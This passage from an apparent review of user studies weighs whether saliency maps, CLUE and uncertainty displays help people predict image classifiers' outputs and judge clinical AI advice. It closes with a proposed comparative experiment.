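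Designers often expect viewers to use a heatmap to check which part of an image the network relied on. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography participants saw a heatmap beside an abnormality score so that they could tell whether the score came from the right part of the X-ray. This check can expose a network that relies on the background. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier experiment with a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Seeing explanations of ten predictions lowered people's trust in the classifier, as intended. But the check can fail to reveal a near-tie between "wolf" and "husky", because the maps for both classes highlight the animal.

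Highlighting random words can also increase people's trust in a classifier's predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan that found this effect when people used a classifier to help them spot deceptive reviews.

### Predicting what the classifier will recognise

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people predict a network's output. They recruited 64 people with technical backgrounds and used VGG-16, retrained to recognise 20 classes of object. A photograph could contain several objects, so the network gave each class its own score between 0 and 1 and reported every class whose score was above a threshold.

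Participants judged 14 photographs. For half of them, they predicted whether the network would recognise a cat, and for the other half, a horse. They could consult 12 similar photographs for which they knew the network's output. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Independently of that, half saw bar charts of the highest class scores. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were judging.

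The maps raised participants' accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7%, which is less than one extra correct answer per person. The scores had no significant effect. The network had recognised the animal in six photographs, missed it in four and reported one that wasn't there in four. Someone who always answered "yes" would therefore have scored 71%, although participants didn't know the proportions. They also expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%.

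Participants were much better at predicting the network's successes (79.4%) than its false detections (46.9%) or misses (36.7%). The paper's conclusion instead gives 49.2% for false detections and 43.8% for misses, which fit the averages for participants who saw maps. If these figures do describe that group, roughly 70% of the maps' benefit came from better predictions of misses, where accuracy rose from about 30% without maps to 44% with them, and most of the rest came from false detections. But Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against comparing the types of outcome, partly because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks.

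The maps of missed animals were almost useless because they usually highlighted very little. A class map marks evidence that supports a class, but it can't show that evidence is absent. A person can point out that a cat's ears are hidden, but the network doesn't divide a picture into meaningful parts and identify which are missing. Any improvement in predicting misses may have come from the maps of recognised animals, which showed participants which features the network responds to.

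The maps also changed what participants noticed. With maps, 83.9% of the features they listed as important to the network were ones a map could highlight, such as ears and legs. Without maps, the share was 54.6%. Participants who saw maps mentioned colour and background less often. If a classification is uncertain because the photograph is dark or blurred, a map may draw attention away from the cause.

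Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment left out photographs with scores close to the threshold, which are the cases that matter most here. Participants in pilot studies had found the output almost unpredictable for such scores, so the researchers chose photographs with mid-range scores.

### Predicting when a model will be unsure

Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE's altered inputs help people recognise what makes a model uncertain. Their main user study used tables of data about law students and criminal defendants, not images. For each question, participants saw one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third.

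Four groups of ten machine-learning graduate students answered 18 questions each. The groups differed only in where the certain case came from. The table gives their accuracy overall and by whether the model was certain about the third case.

| Source of the certain case | All questions | Model certain | Model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Real case chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
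| Real case chosen at random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Single gradient step | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

Every group did well when the model was uncertain. A pilot participant had paired each third case with an uncertain example that resembled it, so "uncertain" was the tempting answer. CLUE did better because it helped people see when a difference was enough to make the model certain. People shown the gradient step did worse than those shown a random case, which suggests that a poor explanation can mislead people.

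A smaller study used handwritten digits. Two groups of five graduate students saw five digits labelled "certain" or "uncertain" and then predicted the model's uncertainty about ten more. The group that also saw CLUE's altered versions of the uncertain digits was right 88% of the time, compared with 67% for the other group. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny, and the second group saw no explanation, so an uncertainty map might have helped as much.

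Neither study tested whether people could tell a right prediction from a wrong one. A viewer rarely needs to guess how uncertain a model is, because the software can display that. The ability to guess it is more useful to a developer who wants to know what kinds of images to collect.

### Rating a mistake as justified

In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people two saliency maps for each animal photograph that a network had misclassified, one for the correct class and one for the predicted class. Participants rated how far they agreed that the maps justified the mistake, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each survey received about 20 to 25 responses. The averages for nine mapping methods ranged only from 3.11 to 3.38, slightly above the neutral score of 3.

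A high rating means the mistake seemed understandable to someone who already knew it was a mistake. It doesn't show that the map was faithful to the network, or that the person would have caught the error unaided. It could even be a bad sign, because a map that makes "wolf" look reasonable for a photograph of a husky may persuade a viewer who doesn't know the answer.

Another of their surveys shows that the ratings are a poor measure of how well a map identifies evidence for a particular class. Participants saw maps for the network's four most probable classes and tried to pick the one for the correct class. With FullGrad they chose correctly 23.7% of the time, no better than guessing, yet FullGrad had the second-highest rating for justifying mistakes. Grad-CAM did best, at 43.9%, followed by a method that produces contrast maps, at 35.8%. Even with Grad-CAM, people picked the wrong map more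 than half the time, so seeing several class maps side by side may not help them much.

### Clinicians who see the uncertainty

More recent studies show clinicians a measure of uncertainty and record how they respond. Many report how often clinicians agree with the software or how much they trust it, but less agreement isn't always an improvement. Suppose a classifier labels 100 uncertain images and gets 40 right:

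| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Labels judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 42 |
| B | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 50 |
| C | 32 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 68 |

Viewers of display B accept fewer wrong labels than viewers of display A, but only because they accept fewer labels overall. Display C is the only one that helps viewers tell correct labels from wrong ones.

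Too little trust in software can be a larger problem than too much. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose own answer was wrong failed to switch to correct advice in 1,245 of 1,384 cases. When their own answer was right and the advice was wrong, they followed the advice in 82 of 569 cases. A display that simply made these doctors more cautious about the advice would probably do harm.

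Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians on breast ultrasound images. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the software's diagnosis. Later stages added class probabilities, the suspected location of the tumour, and finally areas marked as high or low confidence. When the top probability was below 90%, trust and agreement fell by almost 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and clinicians took longer to decide.

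The effect on accuracy is unclear. Rezaeian and colleagues report a significant fall of 1.5 percentage points at high confidence, which they attribute to over-reliance, and a non-significant fall of 8.7 points at low confidence. These figures look like a misprint, because they imply that one standard error is about 32 times the other, whereas the two are nearly equal for trust, agreement and time. Swapping either the two effects or the two p-values would make the standard errors for accuracy nearly equal too. The significant fall would be at high confidence if the effects were swapped, and at low confidence if the p-values were.

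Even if the figures are correct, the low-confidence images may have been harder. The clinicians also went through the stages in a fixed order, and the paper doesn't report accuracy for each stage. The experiment therefore can't show whether marking areas of high and low confidence improved their diagnoses.

The study by Wang, Duell and colleagues comes closest to testing how an uncertainty map affects people's decisions. Five medical experts judged nine predictions about blood cells. Three predictions were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts first saw the label and its uncertainty score and said how much they agreed. They then saw the uncertainty map and said whether it had changed their confidence in the label.

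Before seeing the map, the experts agreed with wrong labels in 12 of 30 responses. Wang, Duell and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent over-reliance. But half of the wrong labels had low uncertainty scores, which encouraged the experts to trust those labels.

The maps tended to raise experts' confidence in right labels and lower it in wrong labels with high uncertainty. The results for wrong labels with low uncertainty were mixed. In four of the 15 responses, the map made the expert more confident in the wrong label, each time because it matched the expert's doubts. A map that matches an expert's doubts may therefore make the software seem competent and its label more believable. The experts didn't give a new diagnosis after seeing the map, and no comparison group answered the same questions without a map.

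Other studies focus more on trust or confidence than on whether decisions were correct. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed software that outlined diseased tissue on scans. Showing the uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Greater trust is an improvement only if the outlines were accurate enough to justify it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy. Explanations did not significantly change their trust or reliance, but those who found them helpful became more confident in some estimates and less confident in others. This would be useful if their confidence rose for the more accurate estimates.

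Some evidence favours showing a plain number. Rezaeian and colleagues cite a study of income prediction by Zhang and colleagues, in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but SHAP explanations had no significant effect. The wording matters too. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites a skin-cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which people relied on the model more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty as a frequency. For the grey animal, software could show that the classifier is right in about 41 of 100 similar cases, if its probabilities are well calibrated.

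### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have compared people's decisions about the same low-confidence images when they see a class map, a contrast map, an uncertainty map or only a probability. Researchers could show participants the probability and randomly assign each person to also see one of the three maps or no map. Another group could see randomly chosen regions highlighted, to measure how much highlighting persuades people by itself.

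*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* already uses part of this design. Participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first alone and then with the software's output. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw saliency maps. Comparing the diagnoses made before and after can show how many errors the software corrects and how many it causes.

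The images would need to include near-ties between classes, cases with little evidence for any class, and some images that people find difficult. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) found only weak correlations (0.24 to 0.55) between the uncertainty of eight networks and disagreement among the people who labelled the images. Many images on which a network is uncertain may therefore look clear to a viewer, who can name the animal without a map.

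The experiment would also have to be much larger than the one with five medical experts, which produced 45 responses. Researchers would need about 350 independent decisions per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of correct decisions from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if each person makes several decisions. They should also record how long each decision takes. Participants in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted information that suited the task and didn't clutter the screen, so a second or third map would have to improve decisions enough to justify the extra time and space.
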